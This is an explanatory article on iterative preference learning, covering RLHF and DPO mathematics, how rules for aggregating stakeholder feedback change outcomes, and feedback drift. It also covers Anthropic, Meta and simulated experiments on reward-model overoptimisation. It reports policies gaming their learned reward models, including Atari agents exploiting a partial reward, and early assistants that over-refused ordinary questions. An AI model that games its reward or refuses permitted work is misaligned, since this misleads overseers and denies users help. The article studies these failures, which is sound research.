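# Iterative preference learning with feedback from several stakeholder groups

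## How a model learns from comparisons, and where the groups come in

Iterative preference learning trains an AI system, usually a language model, on people's judgements of its outputs. People look at two outputs to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers retrain the system on those choices, people compare outputs from the new version, and the cycle repeats. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces it to a 2017 paper on training agents to play Atari games from people's preferences. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. The people comparing outputs often want different things, so the training procedure also has to combine their choices.

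*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that builds an assistant to help American high school students apply to college, and trains it on its customers' feedback. When a student asks "How should I get ready to apply?", one possible answer covers essays, interviews and deadlines. Another says less about essays and explains the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. Students from richer families prefer the first answer because they have no use for the grant, and students from poorer families prefer the second. Most of the customers come from richer families, so most of the choices favour the first answer, and training makes the assistant mention the grant less often. This helps the majority a little but deprives poorer students of advice they need to work out how to pay for college, even though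 nobody at the company decided that their preference should count for less.

### One round, step by step

Developers start with a language model that can continue text and train it on example answers until it responds to questions. The result is the first policy. A policy is the model under training, seen as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) defines each round that follows as collecting comparisons of the current policy's outputs, training a reward model on them, and training the policy against the reward model.

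For a prompt *x*, the current policy produces two outputs, *y*₁ and *y*₂. A labeller (anyone who gives comparisons or ratings, paid or not) picks the better one, and that choice is one comparison. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for later systems, used 33,000 prompts for this stage, according to Lambert.

Labellers cannot judge every output that a policy might produce, so developers train a second model to predict their choices. This reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer, which gives a single number, the score *r*(*x*, *y*), where the original gave a next word. The Bradley-Terry model connects scores to choices. It assumes that the chance of preferring one output to another is a logistic function of the difference in their scores:

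$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here *P* is the probability that a labeller prefers *y*₁ to *y*₂ as a response to *x*, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. *P* depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change any prediction.

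Training sets the scores by minimising a cross-entropy loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where *y*_c is the output the labeller chose, *y*_r the one the labeller rejected, and log the natural logarithm. Suppose the reward model gives the essay answer 1.2 and the grant answer 0.2. The difference is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is 0.73, so the reward model predicts that labellers will prefer the essay answer 73% of the time. If a labeller does choose it, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeller chooses the grant answer, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and the correction to the scores is nearly three times as large.

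In the last step developers train the policy to produce outputs with high scores, subject to a penalty for moving too far from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

π is the policy being trained, and π_ref is the starting policy. The first term is the average score when prompts come from a dataset *D* and outputs from π. KL divergence measures how far the trained policy's output distribution has moved from the starting policy's, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. In practice, developers subtract β times log(π/π_ref) from the score of each output. If the starting policy gave an answer with probability 1 in 100 and the trained policy gives it with probability 1 in 10, the log ratio is 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the penalty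 is 0.23. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only near the outputs it learned from, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

When labellers disagree, β also affects how strongly the trained policy favours the majority's choice. The policy that maximises the objective multiplies the starting probability of each output by e^(*r*/β) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. If two outputs were equally likely at the start and have scores of 1.2 and 0.2, the best policy with β at 1 gives the first output 73% of the time, which matches the predicted share of labellers who prefer it. With β at 0.1, the second output appears about once in 22,000 answers. Real training runs stop short of this optimum, but a small β still pushes them towards giving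 nearly everyone the first output, even though more than a quarter of the comparisons favour the second.

### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses the same exact form to skip a stage. If every set of scores has a best policy, the relation also runs backwards, and any policy implies the scores for which it would be the best one. Solving for the score gives β log(π(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model compares two outputs to the same prompt, so that term cancels. Putting what remains into the loss above gives

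$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

which contains no reward model at all. Developers can minimise it directly on a file of comparisons, as they would in ordinary supervised training, and each step raises the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one. Lambert reports that in several controlled tests DPO came out slightly behind reinforcement learning, and that developers of leading models still use it widely because it is simple. It offers no escape from disagreement among labellers. As Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out, DPO replaces the explicit scores with implicit ones and leaves open whose preferences count.

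### Why one round is not enough

The comparisons in the first round cover outputs from the starting policy. Training then pushes the policy towards high scores, and the reward model has to score outputs unlike any in its training data. Wolf and colleagues add that reward models tend to be poorly calibrated at high scores in any case. Suppose the first outputs ran from 50 to 200 words and labellers usually preferred the longer one. A reward model could fit those choices well by scoring length, and nothing in the data would correct it when the policy began writing 2,000 words. Past some point, higher scores no longer correspond to outputs that people prefer, which researchers call overoptimisation. The KL penalty delays that point by keeping the policy close to the starting policy, but it also limits how much the policy can improve.

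A second round addresses the cause of the problem, because labellers now compare outputs from the trained policy and the next reward model learns from those comparisons. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls training on a fixed set of comparisons offline RLHF and collecting new ones during training online RLHF. Training in rounds is online RLHF done in batches. New comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, but Lambert writes that by 2026 leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training. Preference training is now one of several components, alongside reinforcement learning on mathematics and other tasks where a program can check the answer.

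### Whose comparisons, and which rule

None of the equations above has a symbol for the person who made the choice. Suppose that 80% of the students who use the college assistant come from richer families, and that every student is certain which answer is better. Developers usually work with pooled labels, which combine the comparisons from all labellers in one dataset without recording who made each one. In that dataset the essay answer wins 80% of the time, and the reward model fits a score difference of log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. A single student who wavered, and picked the essay answer four times out of five, would produce the same data and scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues call the missing information hidden context, meaning something that affects the feedback but is not an input to the reward model.

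In the example, the missing information is the student's stakeholder group, a set of people whom the system affects and who share an interest or outlook that other groups do not. Labellers and stakeholders need not be the same people. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) starts with everyone a system will affect and considers how to choose a smaller group of them to query. Developers have mostly recruited labellers through services such as Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI. The paper suggests borrowing from the methods used to select citizens' assemblies, and notes that some stakeholders, such as small children, would need someone to answer on their behalf.

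Even with a perfectly representative set of labellers, developers face a second choice, which is the aggregation rule. This is the procedure, explicit or implied, that turns many people's preferences into one ranking or policy. Pooling implies a rule close to the Borda count, an old voting method, whether or not the developers know it. It is easiest to see how much the rule matters by adding a third answer and inventing scores, from 0 to 10, for how much each answer would help each of seven students.

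| Students | A: essays and interviews only | B: the same, plus one line naming the grant | C: a full guide to the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four from richer families | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Two from poorer families who know how aid works | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| One from a poorer family, the first in it to apply | 0 | 2 | 9 |

Majority rule picks whichever of two options more than half the voters prefer. Answer A beats B by four votes to three and beats C by the same margin. That makes A the Condorcet winner, the option that beats each of the others in a one-on-one majority vote.

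The Borda count ranks each option by how often it beats the others across all voters' rankings. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. B wins with 9 points from two first places and five second places, and no student ranks it last. A gets 8 points from its four first places, and C gets 4.

The sum of utilities for each option is the total of its numbers in the table, each multiplied by the number of students in that row. B wins again, with 48 against 42 for A and 37 for C, but the match with the Borda result is a coincidence. If the four richer students valued B at 5 instead of 7, every student's ranking and the Borda result would stay the same, but A would have the highest sum, with 42 to B's 40.

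The maximin rule picks the option under which the worst-off group does best. The lowest number is 0 in A's column, 2 in B's and 4 in C's. The rule therefore picks C, although six of the seven students prefer B to C.

So each of the three answers follows from a respectable rule, and better data about the seven students would not settle which rule to use. Some rules also fail to give an answer. Conitzer and colleagues construct an electorate of 23 voters and three options, X, Y and Z, in which 12 voters prefer X to Y, 13 prefer Y to Z and 15 prefer Z to X. Every option loses to another, so there is no Condorcet winner. The Borda count picks Z. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and counts again, picks X, and a method that discards the narrowest of the three majorities picks Y. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that such problems are general. If a rule accepts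 any set of rankings, respects unanimous preferences and ranks two options only by how people rank those two, it must let one person decide everything, so every usable rule gives up at least one of those conditions.

The rules also differ in what data a developer has to collect. Majority rule and the Borda count require only people's rankings. The sum of utilities and maximin require a measure of how much each answer matters to each person, on a scale where one person's gain can be compared with another's loss. Maximin over groups also requires a record of who belongs to which group. A comparison records which answer a person preferred but not how strongly, and pooled labels also leave out the person's group.

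### Feedback drift

Rounds take time, and the feedback given on the same kind of output may change from one round to the next. This is feedback drift. It is separate from the change in the outputs themselves, which is the purpose of training, and it has three possible sources.

Answers can change between rounds of comparisons because different people are giving them. A company that changes its recruiting service for labellers, or opens its assistant to a new country, has a new mix of stakeholder groups among its labellers even if nobody has changed their mind. The same people's preferences may also change. Siththaranjan and colleagues mention labellers whose preferences depend on the day of the week or the month. Conitzer and colleagues doubt that people have fixed preferences at all, citing work on kidney allocation in which people became indecisive when their answers had moral implications.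 Finally, the model itself may change people's preferences. Someone who has spent a month reading long, confident answers may come to expect that style and mark down a short, careful answer they would have preferred before.

When preferences drift, developers must also decide how to combine comparisons from different rounds. Suppose the essay answer wins 80% of comparisons in the first round and 40% in the second, and the developers pool equal numbers from both. It wins 60% of the combined set, so the reward model scores it 0.41 higher than the grant answer, although current labellers prefer the grant answer by three to two. Whether recent comparisons should get more weight depends on why preferences changed, which the pooled labels don't show. More weight is right if the labellers have reconsidered. If the company has merely hired from a different group, it silently lets the newcomers decide,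 and if the model itself has shifted people's standards, the recent comparisons are less trustworthy than the older ones.

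## Weekly retraining at Anthropic and Meta, 2022 to 2023

Researchers collected comparisons during training from the start of modern RLHF. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them the score. A contractor watched two clips of the agent, each lasting one to two seconds, and picked the better one, usually within five seconds. Three processes ran at the same time: the agent practised against the current reward model, the software picked pairs of clips from that practice and sent them to the contractor, and the reward model learned from all the answers so far. The researchers kept asking for comparisons throughout training, though less often as it went on.

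"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) also tested collecting every comparison at the start. A program replaced the human contractors and always preferred the clip with the higher true score, which ruled out human error and disagreement. The agents still did badly because the reward model captured only part of what earned points, and they pursued that part to strange lengths. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies of repeated shots. A single batch of comparisons can therefore fail even when one consistent judge supplies all of it.

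### Anthropic's five weeks of updates

Five years later Anthropic applied the idea to a chat assistant. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), paid workers held open-ended conversations with 52-billion-parameter language models and chose the more helpful of two responses at each turn. In a separate red-teaming task, workers tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful one.

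Anthropic collected the comparisons in three stages. In the first, the responses came from a starting model that had not been trained on human comparisons. In the second, Anthropic used rejection sampling, in which the starting model wrote several responses, usually 16, and a reward model trained on the first stage's comparisons selected the best. In the third, workers talked to models trained with RLHF, which Anthropic updated roughly every week for about five weeks.

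| Source of the outputs | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons | Final reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Rejection sampling | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| Successive RLHF models | 22,000 | none | 67% |

Each week the researchers had workers compare responses from their best policy, added the new comparisons to all the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies on the combined data. They trained each policy afresh instead of continuing from the last one, so a flaw in one week's policy could carry over to the next only through the comparisons.

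Reinforcement learning makes a policy's outputs less varied, and labellers have little basis for preferring one of two nearly identical responses. The researchers therefore deployed several snapshots at once, taken from different points in a training run and from different weeks. This also let them compare older and newer models directly.

Anthropic had reason to want fresh data. In one experiment, it split its comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of the two. Both reward models gave the policy similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign of overoptimisation. The KL penalty did little to prevent this because its weight was 0.001 and the divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty rarely exceeded 0.1 points of score.

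Workers clearly preferred the weekly-updated assistant to one trained on the first two datasets alone. But the updated assistant had about 20% more data and better training settings, so the researchers ran a controlled test. They trained one policy on the 44,000 comparisons from the starting model, and another on about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three stages. They matched the total amount of data and the settings, and trained both policies only for helpfulness. Workers clearly preferred the policy trained on data from all three stages.

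The source of the comparisons therefore matters as well as their number. It is less clear how much of the gain came from the weekly rounds, because a third of the mixture came from rejection sampling. The judges in the test were also paid workers, so the test measured the preferences of the same kind of people who had supplied the training data.

### Why the reward model's accuracy fell

The final reward model was trained on all three kinds of data, but its accuracy at predicting workers' choices fell from 74% to 67% as the models producing the outputs improved. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the reward model lost more than a quarter of its advantage over chance.

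This does not necessarily mean that the reward model had got worse, because people's choices are harder to predict when two responses are close in quality. Under the Bradley-Terry model, even a perfect reward model would be right only 74% of the time on pairs whose scores differ by 1.05, and 67% on pairs that differ by 0.71. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), which describes Meta's openly released family of models, supports this explanation. Meta's labellers also recorded how much better their chosen response was. Its helpfulness reward model predicted 80.7% of choices correctly when labellers called the response "significantly better", but only 54.7% when they called it negligibly better or were unsure.

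Bai and colleagues give two other explanations for the fall. The data contains fewer examples of very good responses, and telling such responses apart may take a more capable reward model. People may also disagree more about good responses. Two competent answers may differ mainly in length, tone or caution, and different groups may have different preferences about these. It is impossible to tell from pooled labels how much of the fall comes from this disagreement.

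Fresh comparisons also did not stop the reward model from overrating the final weekly models. Its scores predicted a much larger improvement than workers' choices showed. Part of the gap arose because the reward model scored one response at the end of an existing conversation, whereas workers judged models that had written every turn. The researchers also list errors by the reward model among the causes.

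### Who the labellers were

The feedback came from a small number of people. Anthropic invited experienced US workers on Mechanical Turk and found that about 20 of them had produced roughly 80% of the data. Researchers read their conversations and kept working with those who wrote varied and sophisticated ones. They also hired workers through Upwork. They largely let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and did not select them by how often their choices matched anyone else's.

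If 20 people supply four-fifths of a dataset, each accounts for 4% of it on average. Pooling also gives faster workers more influence, since someone who completes twice as many conversations contributes about twice as many comparisons. Workers could mark how strongly they preferred a response, but Anthropic used these ratings only to discard the weakest preferences, and weighted the rest equally.

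When Anthropic's researchers labelled about 320 of the comparisons themselves, they agreed with the workers around 63% of the time, a rate Bai and colleagues call poor compared with similar projects. Either mistakes or different preferences could explain this rate. Two people who each choose the objectively better response three times out of four, and make their mistakes independently, would agree about 63% of the time, as would two people who never make mistakes but have opposite preferences in 37% of cases. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, which suggests that some of the disagreement was random error that cancelled out in training.

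The group of workers also changed during the project, and the researchers expected that its quality had improved. They warn that this makes the weekly updates harder to evaluate. Their controlled test does not remove the problem. The comparisons from the RLHF models were also the most recent, so some of the gain may have come from better workers.

The workers' feedback may also have drifted. When they rated a set of models that had not been trained with RLHF, the gaps between the models were smaller than in an earlier test of similar models. The researchers thought this was mainly because they had changed how they generated the responses. But they also suggested that the mix of workers might have changed, or that workers might have expected more after weeks of talking to better assistants.

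### Helpfulness against harmlessness

The two kinds of comparison often conflicted. More detailed instructions for robbing a bank, for example, are more helpful to the person who asks for them but also more harmful. Reward models trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other. The conflict resembles one between two stakeholder groups, the people who ask for something and the people the answer could hurt, although the same workforce supplied both sets of judgements.

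Larger reward models were better at learning from helpfulness and harmlessness data together. In one experiment, raising the weight on the harmlessness data from 1 to 10 increased the error rate on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Size can help because the prompt usually shows which standard applies, so a capable model can learn to score full answers higher when a question is ordinary and refusals higher when it is dangerous. A larger model could not solve the college assistant's problem this way, because "How should I get ready to apply?" does not show whether the student needs a grant.

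Balancing helpfulness and harmlessness in the policy was harder. Early versions gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Refusing is easy to learn and scores high on harmlessness, so training had overshot on harmlessness while helpfulness could still improve.

The way Anthropic collected the data contributed to this. Red-teamers chose the more harmful response, and the conversation continued from there. The model therefore learned what to avoid, but the data contained few sophisticated answers to people who kept asking for something harmful. The researchers wanted the model to act as a "hostage negotiator", explaining the problem with the request and perhaps talking the person out of it.

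The developers partly fixed the imbalance by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. That share acted as part of the aggregation rule because it set the weight of one aim relative to the other. The developers chose it themselves, since the workers' comparisons could not determine it. The weekly rounds collected no red-teaming comparisons, so only helpfulness benefited from new data.

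### Llama 2's successive versions

Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, nearly nine times Anthropic's total, and received them in weekly batches. For each comparison, a labeller wrote a prompt and chose between responses from two versions of the model. Meta trained five successive RLHF versions, V1 to V5.

Before training each new version of the model, Touvron and colleagues had labellers compare responses from the latest version, to keep the reward model accurate as the outputs changed. They also included responses from the previous version, which let them check whether the latest one was better.

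Starting from the latest version could also make the next one worse at some tasks. Until V4, Meta trained each new version only on answers the reward model selected in rejection sampling. V3 was trained only on answers generated by V2, and it was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. For later versions, Meta added the best answers from all previous ones. Touvron and colleagues say this solved the problem but give no figures. Wolf and colleagues later ran controlled tests of ways to carry data between rounds.

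Meta made more use of strength of preference than Anthropic did. It added a margin *m* to the loss for the reward model:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m\big)$$

The margin is large when the labeller calls the chosen response significantly better, and small when the two are close. If the chosen response already scores 1.0 more than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31 without a margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1, so the margin makes training push the scores further apart. The margin made the reward model for helpfulness more accurate, especially on clearly different responses. But the method treats "significantly better" as if it meant the same thing to every labeller, so someone who uses the phrase freely gains influence over the scores.

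Meta also trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and combined them with an explicit rule. Write *R*_h for the helpfulness score and *R*_s for the safety score, each between 0 and 1:

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ is tagged as risky, or } R_s(x,y) < 0.15 \\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Under Meta's rule, a response to an ordinary prompt that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety gets a combined score of 0.1, because its safety score is below the threshold. A response that scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety gets 0.5 and ranks higher. Above the threshold, safety has no further effect on an ordinary prompt, so the more helpful response ranks higher even if it is somewhat less safe. Anthropic's mixture instead trades helpfulness against safety at all scores. On Meta's test data, 89% of the responses below the threshold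 were unsafe, but the threshold missed 45% of the unsafe responses.

Before training began, Meta removed every safety comparison in which a labeller had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it believed that safer responses would also be the ones people preferred. This excluded one kind of disagreement, since labellers who thought Meta's safety guidelines too strict could not change the reward model by choosing a response that broke those guidelines.

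### Human comparisons in 2025 and 2026

These assistants are several generations old, but developers still train in rounds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production as an ongoing process in which developers update the comparisons, prompts, safety policies and reward models. This description does not show how much of the feedback still comes from people.

Human comparisons remained central to at least one large product at Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Development began in January 2024, and the last eight versions reached users between August 2024 and April 2025. The reward came mainly from trained labellers' choices. AI judges helped by checking responses for problems such as needless refusals and a preachy tone.

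The report also measures how quickly a reward model goes out of date. Meta trained four reward models in succession, each on all the comparisons available by a given date in 2024, and tested each on all four batches. The table gives the share of labellers' choices in recorded conversations that each model predicted correctly.

| Reward model trained on data up to | 23 September batch | 18 October batch | 18 November batch | 29 December batch |
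|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September reward model was right 72.5% of the time on the September batch and 57.2% of the time on the October batch, less than a month later. On the October conversations that labellers held live with the model, it did no better than chance. Retraining with the October comparisons raised accuracy on the October batch to 72.1%.

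Accuracy on old batches held steady as new data arrived. If labellers had begun to reverse their earlier judgements on the same kind of output, training on the new comparisons should have made the old ones harder to predict. The decline on new batches was therefore probably due more to changes in the conversations and outputs than to feedback drift. Nie and colleagues attribute the steady accuracy on old batches to their decision to keep the labelling guidelines nearly constant.

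Retraining did not prevent overoptimisation. The reward model scored version 12 higher than its predecessor in 70.7% of cases on users' conversations, but in only 43.7% on internal conversations. When Meta tested the version on real users, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The developers then decided to keep the reward model's win rates below 65%, and later versions improved engagement again.

Nie and colleagues also had three labellers judge the same pairs. They trained one reward model only on unanimous choices and another on one randomly picked labeller's choice per pair. Both models were correct about 71% of the time on pairs where all three labellers had agreed. They conclude that a reward model can often learn shared preferences from conflicting labels. But the unanimous test pairs exclude the cases where labellers disagreed. When the test set included those cases, with one random label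 for each pair, both models scored between 59% and 60%, hardly better than a reward model with no training on these labels.

Other developers have replaced human comparisons with AI judgements. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in late 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and a model also ranks outputs in place of human raters. Developers then choose whose preferences count by writing the principles, sometimes with public input, rather than by recruiting labellers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that AI feedback is easy to scale but may carry over the judge's biases. Using a fixed judge and fixed principles also removes drift among labellers, though the standard can still change if developers replace either one.

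*Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open model, uses no new human labels. An existing open reward model scores every response as the policy learns. *Rufus-Air* still calls this stage RLHF. It takes the prompts from the dataset that Anthropic released from its 2022 project, but does not train on the workers' choices between responses. Any human preferences in this stage come from the reward model's training data, so anyone who uses that model also adopts the aggregation rule its makers applied.

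These reports show that "RLHF" in 2026 can mean either a year of repeated comparisons by trained labellers or a training run with no human comparisons. How common each approach is across the industry cannot be determined from them.

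## Four simulated rounds: what repetition repairs and what it does not

Anthropic and Meta both found that their reward models overrated some of the later policies. Measuring that error precisely takes more human judgements than most researchers can afford. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost by replacing people with a large "gold" reward model and treating its score as the truth. The gold model labels pairs of responses, a smaller reward model learns from the labels, and the policy trains against the smaller model. Because the gold model can score any number of responses at little cost, researchers can track both models' scores as the policy trains.

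### Overoptimisation in a single round

The gold model in this experiment had 6 billion parameters, and the learned reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion. As the policy trained, the learned score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that one formula fitted the gold score well:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

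*R* is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, and *d* measures how far the policy has moved. The constant α governs the early gains, and β (here not the weight of the KL penalty) governs how strongly overoptimisation lowers the score. The gain peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at *d* = e^(α/β). So whatever the two constants are, a policy that moves about 2.7 times as far as the best distance has the same gold score as the starting policy.

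Larger reward models had a lower β, so their gold scores began to fall later. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the true score.

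Gao and colleagues also used their formula to predict what several rounds would do. Suppose developers split a total distance *d* into *k* equal rounds, and each new reward model starts the curve afresh with the same α and β. The gains then add up to

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

Repeating the process for *k* rounds adds β*d* log *k*. The second round adds 0.69β*d*, the third 0.41β*d* and the fourth 0.29β*d*. The researchers did not run these rounds, and they left open whether the constants stay the same and whether the distances are additive.

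### The four-round experiment

Wolf and colleagues ran four simulated rounds on a small scale. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, their policy 410 million, and their learned reward models 70 million or 160 million. In each round, the current policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled the better one. The researchers trained a new reward model, always from the same base model, and then trained the policy for 6,000 steps of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They used a very light KL penalty (weight 0.0001) and checked the policy every 300 steps on 2,000 instructions it had not seen.

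From the second round on, a developer has old comparisons, reward models and policies. Wolf and colleagues varied what they did with each.

| Decision in each round | Options tested |
|---|---|
| Which comparisons train the new reward model | The newest round's only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; all of them |
| Which reward model scores the policy | The newest; the mean of all scores so far; the lowest of all scores so far; one model with the averaged weights of all |
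| Where the policy starts | The original policy; the last round's policy; a point between the last round's starting and finishing policies |

They repeated nearly every combination with eight random seeds, meaning eight runs that differ only in their random choices.

Keeping all the comparisons worked best. Its advantage was clearest when the policy's KL divergence from the original was between 50 and 200 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). Beyond about 200 nats, the first round's policy collapsed to negative gold scores. By the fourth round, every way of handling the comparisons kept the score positive, provided the policy restarted from the original.

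More data explains some of this improvement. The accumulated dataset had 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round, up from 1,000 in the first, and the experiment has no run with 4,000 comparisons from the original policy alone. But the runs that used only the newest comparisons had 1,000 in every round, and they also improved greatly between the first round and the fourth. These runs are the best evidence that fresh comparisons themselves help, although Wolf and colleagues managed only four seeds for them, fewer than for any other configuration.

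With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores or weights of models from different rounds performed about as well as using only the newest model. With 160 million parameters, using the mean or the lowest score performed substantially better and came close to the results from keeping all comparisons. Both methods require running every past reward model during training, so they need more compute with each round.

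The policy's starting point mattered more. Restarting from the original policy each round was safest, though it discards everything the policy had learned except what survives in the comparisons. Runs that continued from the last policy overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover. Their outputs had lost so much variety that further training did little to help, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a point between the original and last policies gave steady improvement on average, but it did not fix the runs that had overoptimised badly.

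For most methods, the gains flattened after three rounds. This resembles the logarithm in Gao and colleagues' prediction but does not confirm the prediction. Their formula adds up the distances between successive rounds, as if each policy continued from the last, which is the approach that failed in Wolf and colleagues' experiment.

Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds under every design, and average scores did not show all of it. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of learned and gold scores, the two diverged again in every round once the policy had moved far enough, most quickly in the first.

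More rounds are not guaranteed to converge either. Wolf and colleagues borrow a definition of stability from performative prediction, the study of predictions that change what they predict. A reward model is stable if developers can optimise a policy against it, retrain it on that policy's outputs, and get the same reward model back. Repeated retraining reaches a stable point when, among other conditions, a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. Reinforcement learning generally breaks that condition. For example, people may like answers of about 300 words, while the reward model can learn only "longer is better" or "shorter is better". Training on short answers teaches it the first rule, so the policy starts writing 2,000-word answers. Retraining only on those teaches it the second rule, and the policy returns to short answers.

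### Iterative DPO

Training in rounds also works without reinforcement learning. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives a full recipe for iterative DPO with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In each of three rounds, the current policy generated 16 responses to each of 20,000 prompts. A reward model ranked each prompt's responses, and the best and worst became one comparison. The researchers then ran DPO on all the comparisons collected so far, with the original policy as π_ref in every round.

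On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's, the starting model won 10.2% of the time. Ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset raised this to 22.5%, and three rounds raised it to 31.3%. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge tests held up. The team could raise the AlpacaEval score as high as 44.8%, but results on the academic tests then dropped significantly, which looks much like overoptimisation against a benchmark.

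The reward model had been trained on public preference datasets beforehand and did not change, so these rounds produced new outputs but no new human feedback. Dong and colleagues suggest that the rounds still help because a model can usually score unfamiliar responses better than it can write them. However, repetition cannot correct the reward model's own faults. In early runs the researchers saw a strong bias towards long answers, and they chose this type of reward model partly because they could easily subtract a length penalty from its score.

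Dong and colleagues' results with restarts also differ from Wolf and colleagues'. They started each round from the last round's policy, which halved the training time with no loss in performance. The reference point may explain the difference. Dong and colleagues always measured movement from the original policy, with a KL coefficient of 0.1. Wolf and colleagues used a far lighter penalty and, in their interpolated runs, measured movement from each round's new starting point, so the policy could drift further with each round. The models and training methods also differ, and no experiment here separates these possible causes.

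### Why fresh outputs help, and what the guarantee assumes

A fixed dataset poorly covers the responses that a policy learns to give during training. Dong and colleagues cite a measurement from Anthropic's 2022 project, in which the trained policy was on average more than e^25 (about 70 billion) times as likely to give its responses as the starting policy was. Comparisons collected from the starting policy would almost never include such responses.

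In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) prove a bound on the error of a cautious learner that has *n* comparisons and cannot get more. The bound is proportional to √(*C*/*n*), where *C* measures how badly the data cover the responses that matter. If *C* is 100 times larger, the learner needs 100 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. Ye and colleagues expect *C* to be enormous in practice because language models change so much during training.

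One remedy that needs no new labels is to reweight old comparisons. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model during training, giving more weight to the comparisons that best resemble the current policy's outputs. This beat standard RLHF on summarisation and chatbot tasks. However, the method can only shift weight among responses that someone has already judged.

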